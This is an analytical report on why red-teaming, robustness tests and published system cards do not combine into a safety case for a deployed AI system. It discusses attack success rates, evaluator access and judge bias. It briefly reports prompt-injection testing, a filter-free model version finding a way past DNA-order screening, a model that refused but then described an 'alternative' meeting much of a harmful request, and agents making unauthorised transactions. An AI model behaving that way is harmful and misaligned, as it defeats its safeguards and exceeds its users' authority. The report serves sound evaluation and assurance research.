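# Why red-teaming and robustness results do not add up to a safety case for a deployed AI system

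## What is safety evidence, and what is a safety case?

Safety evidence for an AI system is any observable fact that supports a claim about how safe the system is. Much of it comes from tests in which developers attack their own models to find faults, measure how well a filter withstands hostile messages, and inspect data before training on it. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by such evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated context of use. It usually informs a decision, such as whether to release the system. Engineers in the nuclear, railway and defence industries have relied on safety cases for decades, and AI developers, governments and academics have more recently become interested in them.

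A test result supports a much narrower claim than a safety case does. Testers may find that one version of a language model refused 97 of 100 harmful requests. Determining whether a product built on that model is safe for the public is a larger task, which engineers call assurance. The *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), which followed an international scientific exchange in May of that year, defines assurance as the broader process of determining whether a system performs as intended.

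### From training data to a working product

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) divides the lifecycle of an AI system into six stages. Developers collect and clean data. They pre-train a model, which learns broad patterns from billions or trillions of examples, and then post-train it to refine its behaviour. They integrate the model with other software, deploy the result inside the company or to outside users, and then monitor and update it. The stages overlap, and different companies sometimes carry out different stages. Each stage produces artefacts, which are identifiable things that developers or others can test, such as a dataset, a checkpoint (a saved version of a model at one moment in its training), a filter or a finished product.

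The same report separates a model from a system. GPT-5 is a model; ChatGPT is a system, because it combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. One company can also build its system on another's, and the report's example is a customer-service chatbot. Suppose that an online shop runs such an assistant, and that it has four components:

- a general-purpose language model, which the shop buys from an AI developer;
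- a filter, which screens customers' messages and the assistant's replies;
- a document store, which holds the shop's policies and product pages, and from which the assistant looks up passages before it answers;
- a refund tool, through which the assistant can send money to a customer.

The filter is a safeguard, a measure that the shop has added to reduce harm.

In red-teaming, people or programs try to make a system behave harmfully in order to find its faults. A red-teamer might pose as an angry customer and try to talk the assistant into refunding an order that never existed. Robustness testing measures how well a system keeps behaving correctly when its inputs are altered or hostile. A tester might take messages that the filter blocks, misspell the key words and count how many the filter still catches. The two activities overlap because both can use hostile inputs, but red-teamers can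 succeed by finding a single serious fault, whereas a robustness test has to produce a measurement.

Red-teamers increasingly report a number as well. The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that a scoring rule counts as having produced harmful behaviour: if 30 of 1,000 attacks succeed, the rate is 3%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set out what goes into it. A tester starts with a harmful request P, disguises it as P′, and sends it to the system L, which has a configuration φ (its standing instructions, its randomness setting and so on). The system returns a response R = L(P′; φ). A judge J then gives the response a 1 if the attack succeeded and a 0 if it failed. With n requests and one attempt at each, the rate is

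ASR = (1/n) × [J(R₁; P₁) + J(R₂; P₂) + … + J(Rₙ; Pₙ)].

Every symbol on the right stands for something the tester chose. The judge may be a person, a program that searches for certain words, or another language model, and it is often a poor substitute for the standard that matters, such as an expert's ruling on whether the response broke company policy. A rate of 3% therefore means little to a reader who does not know the requests, the configuration and the judge. The *Singapore Consensus 2026* asks evaluation reports to document the system version, the environment, the task, the method used to elicit the behaviour, the criteria for success and the assumptions that connect the result to a risk.

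Suppose now that the shop holds four test results, with figures invented for the purpose.

| Component | Tester | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The AI developer | Red-teaming: 1,000 attacks on the model alone | Attack success rate of 3% |
| Filter | The filter's vendor | Robustness test: 2,000 known attack messages with altered spelling and wording | The filter blocked 95% |
| Document store | The shop's support staff | Accuracy check on a sample of 400 pages | 98% of the pages were correct |
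| Refund tool | The shop's engineers | 300 scripted requests for more than €200 | The tool rejected all 300 |

The shop wants to claim that the assistant is safe enough to answer customers on the public website and to pay them refunds of up to €200 per order. Nobody has tested the assistant as a whole.

### The four parts of a safety case

Safety cases began in the British nuclear industry. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) dates their adoption to 1965, in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Offshore oil and gas followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and the railways after a fire and a derailment in the same period. Regulators, who had prescribed what operators must do, now set goals and required operators to argue that they had met them.

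*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to the most capable general-purpose systems and divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope.

The objectives define "safe enough." In the paper's illustrative sketch, risk is unacceptable if the system has at least a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. The shop would need objectives for smaller harms, perhaps a limit on wrongful refunds per 10,000 conversations and another on disclosures of customers' data.

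The arguments explain why the evidence is sufficient reason to think that the developer has met the objectives, by splitting each objective into smaller claims that together imply it. The evidence is the set of facts that support those claims. It includes test results, and Buhl and colleagues also count mathematical models, formal proofs, expert judgements and records of a company's plans and procedures.

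The scope states which system and safeguards the argument covers, who can use the system, how long the argument holds, and which changes require the developer to write a new safety case. The sketch, for instance, allows for a year of expected improvement in prompting and supporting software, and requires a new one once improvements have used up that margin.

Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the argument persuades them otherwise. This is why Buhl and colleagues insist that neither a collection of relevant information nor a checklist of good practice amounts to a safety case. The shop's four results would all count as evidence, but it has no written objectives or scope, and no argument.

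Habli and colleagues note that much of the work on safety cases for frontier AI considers a model's dangerous capabilities apart from any particular setting. Deployed systems combine models with ordinary software, hardware and human operators, and the safety argument has to cover these too. Even an excellent argument about the shop's language model would not show that the refund tool is safe.

Safety cases also have critics. Habli and colleagues concede that the practice can become a paperwork exercise, as the review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft found, and that it lacks robust evidence of effectiveness. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, but this is weaker evidence than a comparison of accident rates would be.

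### Claims, arguments, evidence and a defeater

The argument is commonly written in claims-arguments-evidence notation, which *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies to AI. A claim is a statement about the world, evidence is data that supports it, and the argument is the inference from the evidence to the claim. An author using the notation has to write out premises that would otherwise go unstated. A small part of the shop's case might read as follows.

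- Claim: the assistant cannot refund more than €200 on a single order.
- Evidence: the refund tool rejected all 300 scripted requests for larger sums.
- Argument: the assistant can pay customers only through this tool, and the scripted requests resemble the ones it will send in use.
- Defeater: the assistant could send three requests for €200 on the same order, and the engineers never tried that.

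A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, or to doubt that the evidence supports it. Here the test result is sound, and the tool may work exactly as its engineers intended, but the result does not establish a limit per order. Barrett and colleagues call this kind of doubt, which concerns the inference from evidence to claim, an undercutting defeater. If the engineers had run their script against a dummy copy of the tool with different settings, the doubt would concern the evidence itself and be an undermining defeater. A bank statement showing a €600 refund would be a rebutting defeater, because it would directly contradict the claim.

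*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) asks the writer of a safety case to explain how they have dealt with each defeater or why it is not a concern. But *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) finds that, in practice, engineers describe defeaters inconsistently and have no standards for documenting them.

Small doubts about the parts of a safety case also add up. Barrett and colleagues took a seven-component fragment of a safety case about cyberattacks and asked how confident one must be in each component to be 95% confident in the conclusion. If the conclusion depends on all seven and they are independent, the confidence levels multiply, so each component requires about 99.3% (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). They caution that the figure applies only to this argument's structure. Several different lines of argument for the same claim could lower the confidence each component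 needs. Still, a full safety case has far more than seven components, and few tests of a language model justify 99.3% confidence in anything very general.

### Composition, propagation and the assurance gap

The AI developer will release new versions of the model behind the shop's assistant, staff will rewrite pages in the document store, and customers will find uses that nobody planned for. A dynamic safety case is one that its owner rechecks and revises whenever the system, its use or the evidence changes. Buhl and colleagues describe this as best practice in other industries, where the safety case is a living document. If the safety case relies on a model refusing harmful requests at a certain rate, the developer should track the actual rate after release, and a new jailbreak (a prompt that gets round the safeguards) should trigger an update. For each update, somebody has to work out which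 claims the change affects and whether the old evidence still supports them.

The shop has to solve two separate problems to turn its table of results into a safety case of this kind. The first, composition, is combining several pieces of evidence, or evidence about several components, into one justified conclusion. For example, the shop has to work out what a 3% attack success rate for the model and a 95% blocking rate for the filter imply about the answers customers will see. The second, propagation, is working out what a result about one artefact still shows after someone has changed that artefact or built it into something else. This problem arises when the AI developer replaces the model, because the 3% was measured on the old version.

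Either problem can occur without the other. If the shop froze all four components for a year, no result would go out of date, but it still would not know how to combine the four results into one conclusion. If it used the model alone, with no filter, documents or tool, it would have nothing to combine, but the next round of training would still put the 3% in doubt. Both problems occur at integration, when a developer places a tested model in new surroundings and joins it to other tested parts.

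This report takes the phrase "assurance gap" from Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, a paper for the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Zhao argues that red-teaming, robustness testing and similar practices yield fragmented evidence, and that developers cannot build rigorous, dynamic safety cases because they have no formal mechanism for combining that evidence or carrying it through the system's lifecycle. The assurance gap is the distance between the test results and the justified conclusion that the owner wants to reach about the deployed system.

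Zhao expresses the composition half of the problem in symbols. A developer has a set of results {E₁, E₂, …, Eₙ} in different formats, and no operation ⊕ combines them all into a verdict. The shop's table, for example, lists the percentages of successful attacks, blocked messages and accurate pages, along with a count of rejected refunds. These figures have no common unit and support no common claim. The other half of the problem is time. Engineers who assemble a safety case by hand produce SC(t₀), a snapshot from the time t₀ when they finished, but a team that deploys new models every week or even every day needs SC(t), an argument that changes with the evidence.

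Zhao's paper supports this diagnosis with reasoning and references to earlier work. It does not survey developers' records, and its only case study uses a hypothetical chatbot to illustrate Zhao's own remedy, a system of machine-readable records. But other researchers have reached similar conclusions. Habli and colleagues criticize the AI safety literature for being fragmented and for leaving open how the parts of a safety argument fit together. The *Singapore Consensus 2026* states that building a safety case requires structured risk assessment that combines the evidence and covers the full lifecycle, the full stack of safety techniques and the interaction between components.

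The lack of a formal operation for combining unlike pieces of evidence, which Zhao describes, does not by itself make a safety case impossible. Engineers in nuclear power have combined such evidence for sixty years, largely by expert judgement. Buhl and colleagues judged in 2024 that AI developers could already write reasonable safety cases with existing techniques, but they had in mind the argument that a system is not capable enough to cause catastrophic harm. According to the *Singapore Consensus 2026*, some developers now report that their evaluations no longer rule out a "high" level of cyber or biological risk. These developers have to argue from their safeguards instead, which requires evidence about several components that must work together and keep working as the system changes.

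## Where is the evidence produced, and who holds it?

Different people produce the evidence for a safety case at different stages of the lifecycle. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a useful example because it came with a detailed system card, a developer's report on a new model's safeguards and test results. The table below draws on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and on SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, on an earlier OpenAI model. SecureBio is a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do in biology, including whether they could help someone misuse it.

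| Stage | Artefact and test | Tester | Record, and who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Training data, which OpenAI filters, partly to reduce personal information | OpenAI | The card mentions the filtering but gives no measurements; any further records are internal |
| Training | Training runs, which automated monitors watch for misbehaviour | OpenAI | Internal alerts and logs; OpenAI encrypts the checkpoints and restricts access to them |
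| Post-training | The model without its production safeguards, against jailbreak prompts | OpenAI, partly using other models as attackers | Refusal rates in the public card |
| Before release | Pre-release checkpoints with the biological filters off, on biology tasks | SecureBio | A report that OpenAI sees first and that the public sees without hazardous details |
| Internal use | The model in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks | OpenAI | A comparison with the previous model in the public card; the full transcripts are internal |
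| Integration | The model with a product's tools, instructions and filters | OpenAI for its own products, other companies for theirs | Some figures in the public card; other companies keep their own results |
| Release and updates | The released model with its safeguards, on refusal tests and in real use | SecureBio and OpenAI | A public refusal rate from SecureBio; OpenAI's monitoring records are internal |

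The online shop with the refund assistant would do its own testing at the integration stage, but it would have only published figures for the earlier stages.

### Different testers, different questions

Organisations red-team for different purposes. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on AI testing in December 2024 with people from academia, government and industry. According to its summary, companies with commercial products may care most about false answers and banned content, while national-security organisations look for society-wide harm. Most exercises test a model separately from any product that will contain it, because testers have limited time.

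A refusal can reassure a team checking whether a model refuses, but leave a team measuring its ability without the data it needs. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on nine tasks from a protein-design project that could have harmful uses. SecureBio wanted to measure the model's ability, but the model refused so often that the remaining runs were too few for firm conclusions. On one task, the model refused in every run, but in many of them it went on to describe an "alternative" that met much of the original request. A scorer looking for refusals would mark such a run as safe, while one looking for correct answers would mark it as evidence of dangerous ability.

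### Tested versions and released versions

Outside evaluators usually work before release, when the developer is still changing the model. SecureBio had access to two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, with OpenAI's biological content filter switched off throughout. One of its tests, BioTIER, has 542 prompts, some of which a model should refuse and some of which it should answer. The newer checkpoint refused fewer of the dangerous prompts than GPT-5.4 had. But GPT-5.4 had been tested with its filters on, so SecureBio could not draw a clear conclusion about how accurately GPT-5.5 would refuse once deployed.

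SecureBio received several checkpoints of GPT-5.6 Sol and published results for one that was "stated to be the representative launch candidate." Its summary gives no identifier that would let a reader match that checkpoint to the released model. SecureBio also tested a "railfree" version, which has no filters and no trained habit of refusing. In one task, which was to design genetic sequences that get past the safety screening at companies that sell DNA, the railfree version found a known but impractical method on most attempts, while the launch candidate refused outright.

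After OpenAI had released the model to a limited set of organisations, SecureBio ran BioTIER on it. The model refused 66% of the high-risk prompts, while the best models refuse more than 90%, and it responded correctly to 99% of the safe prompts. These results don't contradict the others, because the railfree test indicates what a user might obtain after getting past every safeguard, while BioTIER measures how often the model and its safeguards refuse. However, someone who had read only that the launch candidate refused the screening task would have a much more favourable impression of the model than someone who had read the 66% figure.

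A single system card can also mix results from different versions of a system. OpenAI ran its own jailbreak tests on Astra without the safeguards it uses in production. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks, used a "safeguards-enabled checkpoint" when it hid malicious instructions in material the model would read. With 15 attempts per scenario, Gray Swan's attacks had an estimated success rate of 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Both kinds of test are reasonable, but they cover different configurations. OpenAI also warns that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions than those it tested at launch.

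Even a modest change to a model can alter its behaviour. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting AI tests, therefore recommends that testers state whether the tested version differs from the released one and whether they ran unreported tests on earlier versions. It also calls for a timeline of who received the results and when.

### Time and access for outside evaluators

OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with its Astra model before release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and received four, according to a disclosure described in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Several evaluators, including SecureBio, have voluntarily adopted the AEF-1 standard, which sets minimum conditions for their work and states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what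 AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sorts evaluators' access into levels, the lowest of which includes at least 20 business days. Evaluators at this level have black-box access, so they can send messages and read the replies but cannot inspect the model's inner workings. They also receive little information about the model. According to the paper, even 20 days of this access can be expected to reveal only obvious vulnerabilities, because evaluators lack the time to repeat tests or design new ones.

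Developers still largely choose how much access an evaluator gets, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). The paper's examples of deeper access are the pre-release tests that the American and British governments' AI institutes ran on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access like an employee's. This could address the shortage of access, but NPR points out that Accenture has a separate business relationship with Anthropic, to promote the use of Anthropic's tools by other companies.

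Developers see outside testing as an addition to their own work. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes internal teams assessing a model's capabilities first and then its safeguards. Outside assessors can support both steps "where appropriate" by confirming claims, bringing independent methods and supplying missing expertise. An evaluator in this role answers a few questions within an assessment that someone else designed, so its report is unlikely to cover the whole system.

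### Why some results stay private

Evaluators and developers withhold information from each other as well as from the public. Under SecureBio's published practices, the developer sees a report before publication and can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but not unfavourable findings. SecureBio gives the developer overall scores but not the answers to its private tests, so that nobody can tune a model to particular questions. It also keeps a separate set of questions that no outside party receives, and compares scores on these with scores on the rest. So neither side holds everything an outsider would need to repeat the assessment.

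There are good reasons not to publish test materials and results in full. Others can learn a successful attack from its full transcript. When SecureBio quoted a reply from GPT-5.5 about protein-design tools, it blanked out the harmful goal and the names of the correct tools. Publishing a test's questions can also ruin the test, because a developer may train on them, deliberately or not, and a high score is then weak evidence of the model's ability. CSET adds that companies have proprietary data to protect, and that describing how they look for vulnerabilities creates security risks.

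These reasons justify withholding prompts, answers and transcripts, but they are much weaker grounds for withholding the model version, test dates or tester's name. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that Google DeepMind frequently mentions outside assessments of its models without naming the assessors, and argues that legitimate reasons for secrecy fall far short of explaining the current gaps in reporting. *Evaluation Cards* suggests a partial solution. A tester who cannot publish a test plan can publish its hash, a short string of characters calculated from the file. If the tester later shows the plan to a regulator, the regulator can recalculate the hash and confirm that nobody has changed the plan since.

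### What a product builder receives

Suppose the shop is considering building its assistant on Astra and opens the system card. The most relevant results come from tests in simulated workplace applications, such as email and sales software, where OpenAI gave its models ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. It ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions on when the model must stop and ask for the user's approval.

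| Rate of unauthorised transactions | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.8% | 4.3% |

The shop cannot simply adopt one of these figures, because its instructions to the assistant differ from OpenAI's policy, and the results for GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that instructions can matter a great deal. OpenAI also made the tests deliberately hard, so the rates do not predict how often ordinary customers would trigger a wrongful refund. To learn more, the shop would need the failed runs, because the percentages do not show whether the model misread an order, ignored a limit or obeyed someone it should not have trusted.

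The summary can also change. OpenAI published Astra's card on 3 September 2026 and revised it on 9, 22 and 29 September. One revision corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark, because OpenAI had run the test with the wrong configuration. A company that had copied the old scores into its safety documents would have to notice the correction and update the documents.

Product builders hold evidence that model developers lack, and not all of it is written down. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents a process in which an outside assessor examines data, models and test results and interviews the people involved, from managers to end-users. A matrix sets out who is responsible for what at each stage of the lifecycle. The researchers tried the process on a document-tagging tool at a large company and a housing-allocation tool at a public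 agency, and interviewed six experts about it. They report early signs that it is usable and finds problems specific to each system, though two trials cannot show that it makes systems safer.

The EU AI Act requires model developers to share more with regulators than with companies that build products on their models. Under Article 53, the provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation of its testing process and evaluation results, which the EU's AI Office and national authorities can request. The provider must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. Annex XII lists the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, acceptable-use policy, licence, input and output formats and the origin of its training data, but not test results. A provider might therefore give the shop every listed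 item without explaining how the 3% attack success rate was measured. Open-source models are exempt from both duties unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

The Act's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, goes further for models with systemic risk by having signatories send the AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework that covers this kind of reporting, along with its duties under California's law on frontier AI. The Act does not oblige developers to use outside evaluators, but *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* concludes that signatories that do use them probably have to give them access to checkpoints, to versions of the model that do not refuse, and to the model's written reasoning. None of this gives the shop a right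 to see the results.

### How common are these gaps?

Most of the cases above involve one developer and one evaluator. Studies of published reports have found similar gaps at other companies, but these studies have limited samples, and the older ones describe models that developers have since replaced.

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, searched reports and news stories for real red-teaming exercises and compared six, on models such as GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude. The teams were made up of chosen experts, crowdworkers, visitors to a public event, or language models. Crowdworkers and visitors spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while red-teaming in two of the cases reportedly went on for six or seven months before release. Crowdworkers short of time tended to choose attacks that were likely to succeed easily, which left harder areas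 untested.

Feffer and colleagues examined six red-teaming exercises and found no common standard for reporting. Only three of the six led to published examples of harmful behaviour, and only one to a full dataset, of 38,961 attacks. Developers often gave few details of their fixes, so outsiders could not tell whether a fix had worked. The researchers also surveyed 104 research papers on red-teaming and related attacks, and found no agreement on what red-teaming is, who should do it or what an attacker can be assumed to know. Still, in all six cases red-teaming exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. The cases came from public sources, and the researchers acknowledge that these do not represent everything companies do in private.

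In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) from the nonprofit FAR.AI argue that developers should report tests from both before and after they add safeguards. Tests done before show how much harm a model could do if its safeguards failed, and tests done after show whether the safeguards work. A model may look safe only because it knows little, in which case the same safeguards could fail to contain a more capable successor.

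The researchers reviewed what companies had published about seven models and systems. OpenAI had reported both kinds of test for o1, Anthropic only the first kind for Claude 3.5, and Google only the second for Gemini 1.5. DeepSeek had reported no safety tests for R1. The researchers then tested four models themselves. They used a set of chemistry questions to measure potentially dangerous knowledge, and rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make.

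| Model | Accuracy on the chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

The first column does not distinguish GPT-4o from o1, and the second does not distinguish o1 from Gemini 1.5 Pro, even though Gemini had much less knowledge. This supports reporting both kinds of result, but Bowen and colleagues call the exercise a proof of concept rather than a safety evaluation. They had no access to versions of the models without safeguards, so they had to use questions mild enough to avoid refusals. SecureBio has since published both kinds of result for GPT-5.6 Sol.

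The broadest of these studies, the OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?*, examines submissions from 20 organisations, across various countries and industries, to a voluntary reporting scheme launched in February 2025. (The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page counts 25 reports in the first round.) Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) summarise the findings in the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report*. Most of the organisations combined measurements with expert judgement across the lifecycle, but few disclosed their full methods or systematically checked whether their documented controls made a difference in practice. The submissions are self-reported, and organisations that volunteer them are probably more open than those that do not, so the true gaps may be wider.

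## Why can results from different tests not simply be added together?

Complete records would make test results easier to find and check, but the online shop would still not know from them how far each result should change its view of the assistant, or whether two good results should change it twice as much as one. Probability theory provides a way to weigh a single result and the exact conditions under which the weights add up. Tests of AI systems often do not meet those conditions.

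### The weight of one clean test

Testers often report that a model gave no harmful answers. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much this result should count by comparing two hypotheses. The first is that the model is dangerous and gives harmful answers to a share p_u of prompts, and the second is that it is acceptably safe and does so at a lower rate, p_s.

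A dangerous model answers one prompt harmlessly with probability 1 − p_u. If the prompts are independent, it answers all n prompts harmlessly with probability (1 − p_u)ⁿ, and a safe model does so with probability (1 − p_s)ⁿ. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the likelihood ratio of the clean result, Λ₀:

Λ₀ = [(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]ⁿ.

A likelihood ratio is the probability of a result if the system is dangerous, divided by its probability if the system is acceptably safe. A result with a ratio of 1 is no evidence, because dangerous and safe systems would produce it equally often. A ratio of 0.1 means that a dangerous system would produce the result only a tenth as often as a safe one. Someone who thought the two possibilities equally likely before seeing that result should then put the odds at 10 to 1 that the system is safe.

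Kaur expresses the weight of a result in bits, the absolute value of the base-2 logarithm of this ratio. One bit doubles or halves the odds, and two bits change them by a factor of four.

Suppose testers use 520 prompts, the size of a popular public set of harmful requests called AdvBench, and a safe model gives harmful answers half as often as a dangerous one. If dangerous models give harmful answers to 1% of prompts, Λ₀ is (0.99/0.995)⁵²⁰, or about 0.073. A test with no harmful answers then provides 3.78 bits of evidence and multiplies the odds that the model is safe by almost 14. If dangerous models give harmful answers to only 0.1% of prompts, Λ₀ is about 0.77, and the same result provides 0.375 bits and multiplies the odds by only 1.3. A model with a harm rate of 0.1% would give no harmful answers in 59% of such tests, so this result is weak evidence that a model's rate is lower.

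By the same arithmetic, a single failure can be evidence that a model is safe. At the 1% rate, a dangerous model should fail on about five of the 520 prompts and a safe one on two or three, so exactly one failure is 2.77 bits of evidence that the model is the safe one. Kaur emphasises that a run with no failures is stronger evidence than a run with one at this rate, but here both favour the safe model. This comparison applies only to claims about rates. If the claim is that a model cannot produce some output, one reproduced failure comes close to refuting it, and a run with no failures gives it almost no support.

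### Rare harms need very large tests

How much evidence is enough depends on the odds beforehand and on the cost of a mistake. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model would cost L times as much as needlessly delaying a safe one, and that O₀ is the odds, before the test, that the model is dangerous. Kaur shows that the likelihood ratio must then be no higher than τ = 1/(L × O₀). If L is 100 and the odds are even, τ is 0.01. Setting Λ₀ equal to τ and solving for the number of prompts gives approximately

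n ≈ −ln τ / [p_u × (1 − r)],

where r is p_s divided by p_u, or 0.5 in this example. Harm that is ten times rarer requires about ten times as many prompts.

| Harm rate of a dangerous model | Clean prompts needed to halve the odds of danger (τ = 0.5) | Clean prompts needed to cut them to a hundredth (τ = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 92,097 |
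| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 921,028 |

Kaur's "evidential ceiling" is the most that one result can shift the odds within a given budget. Suppose that a developer can run 100,000 prompts and wants only to halve the odds of danger. The formula then gives a limit of ln 2/(100,000 × 0.5), or about 1.4 in 100,000. If dangerous models do harm less often than this, even a perfect result cannot halve the odds. A stricter judge, which also counted borderline answers as harmful, would raise the rate and could make halving them possible, but the result would then be partly about borderline answers.

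Kaur does not claim that any particular catastrophic misuse falls below the limit, because nobody has good estimates of the rates. For any misuse that might fall below it, Kaur recommends relying on other kinds of evidence instead of building larger benchmarks.

All of these figures assume that each prompt is an independent trial. But people write many benchmark prompts as variations on a few templates, and a model that refuses one variation will probably refuse the others. The standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between answers to prompts that share a template. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts provide about as much evidence as 153 independent ones. Kaur treats the correction as an approximation, but any positive correlation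 weakens the evidence from a test with no failures.

### Conditions for adding the bits

Two tests' likelihood ratios can be multiplied, and their logarithms added, only if both results bear on the same claim about the same system and the tests' errors are independent. Errors are independent if, among dangerous systems, a miss by one test does not make a miss by the other more likely, and the same is true of false alarms among safe systems. Under these conditions, if two tests on different sets of 520 prompts each carry 3.78 bits, together they carry 7.56 bits and shift the odds by a factor of almost 190.

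The shop's four results plainly fail the requirement of a common claim, but other failures are harder to spot. Kaur cites Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts drew an answer more harmful than a standard refusal. The testers collected five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card does not report how many were harmful. A reader can estimate that between 0.33% and 3.09% of prompts sometimes draw a harmful answer, but cannot estimate the share of answers that are harmful, which is what matters to users. Adding this result to one that counts answers would mix two rates. In a preliminary review of nine developers' documents, Kaur found only one result with exact counts of both harmful cases and trials.

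The choice of prompts also limits the claim. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 messages from real chatbot users. By one measure of similarity, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 against one another and 0.057 against the real messages. Without a further argument connecting the two, a test with no failures on such prompts is little evidence of how a model will behave with ordinary customers. The comparison does not show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attackers' messages, because no large public collection of those exists.

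Because the tests must all be of the same system, SecureBio's results for a checkpoint with its filters off cannot be added to results for the released product with its filters on. Even when both requirements are met, Kaur's method covers only repeated tests of one kind. The paper leaves open how to combine a clean benchmark with other kinds of evidence, such as a study of the model's internal workings or a trial of how much the model helps human volunteers.

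### When two attack success rates are comparable

Two attack success rates may look alike and still measure different things. Chouldechova and colleagues treat each rate as an estimate of the probability that a stated kind of attack achieves a goal drawn from a stated population, by a stated standard of success. They consider a comparison meaningful when the underlying probabilities are worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and the rates measure those probabilities accurately (measurement validity).

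Their first example comes from a study that compared two ways of attacking a version of Meta's Llama 2 model. One attack adds an optimised string of characters to each request, and it succeeded 31% of the time. The other varies the settings that control how the model picks its words, and it succeeded 89% of the time. But the first attack got one answer to each request, while the second got 392 (eight under each of 49 settings) and counted as successful if the most promising one was harmful. If each answer had only a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 392 would be 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%.

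Chouldechova and colleagues also tested a smaller version of Llama 2 without any special attack. They sent it 160 plain requests, collected 50 answers to each at a high randomness setting, and counted a request as successful if any answer was harmful. The success rate was 83%. The best of 17 attacks in an earlier comparison had reached 88% against the same model, though with a different judge. Much of the success credited to clever attacks may have come from repeated attempts.

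The choice of requests can also make a rate meaningless. The 160 requests were supposed to break AI companies' usage policies, but one of them asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, the researchers judged that only one would clearly break OpenAI's policy if answered and that seven were borderline. A high success rate on such requests does not show that a model is unsafe.

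Judges make mistakes as well, and they may make different mistakes on different systems. Let α be the true probability of success, t the share of truly harmful answers that the judge recognises, and f the share of harmless answers that it wrongly counts as harmful. The rate that testers should expect to measure is

t × α + f × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues imagine two equally safe systems, both with α at 50%, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates can still come out at 46% and 60% if the judge has t = 76% and f = 16% on the first system, but t = 90% and f = 30% on the second. Reporting only the judge's overall accuracy would hide the problem.

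Something similar happens with real models. The researchers cite a study in which a rule-based judge put an attack's success rate at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When ChatGPT was the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%, which reversed the models' order. The shop should therefore not prefer a model with a 3% rate to a rival's model with a 5% rate on those figures alone.

As Chouldechova and colleagues accept, these objections do not apply to red-teaming that only looks for faults.

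### Faults in the testing software

Even carefully defined results depend on software that few readers see. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) examined their own program for checking safety benchmarks. The program alters the test questions and measures how the score responds. On most benchmarks, the score should change when an alteration reverses a question's meaning but hold steady when it affects only the wording or layout. They ran the program on five benchmarks and two small open models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, and recorded the faults in it that had produced believable numbers.

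- One alteration to the layout never reached the model. On two benchmarks, 100% of the prompts were the same as before, although a check elsewhere in the software had put the figures at 0.2% and 1.8%.
- The part of the program that extracts answers could read only 44% of Qwen's replies on one benchmark, and it marked the rest as wrong.
- Mistral scored 99% on a test of social stereotypes, which looked like excellent fairness. But the software had labelled the stereotyped sentence in each pair as the correct one, so the model had almost always preferred the stereotype.
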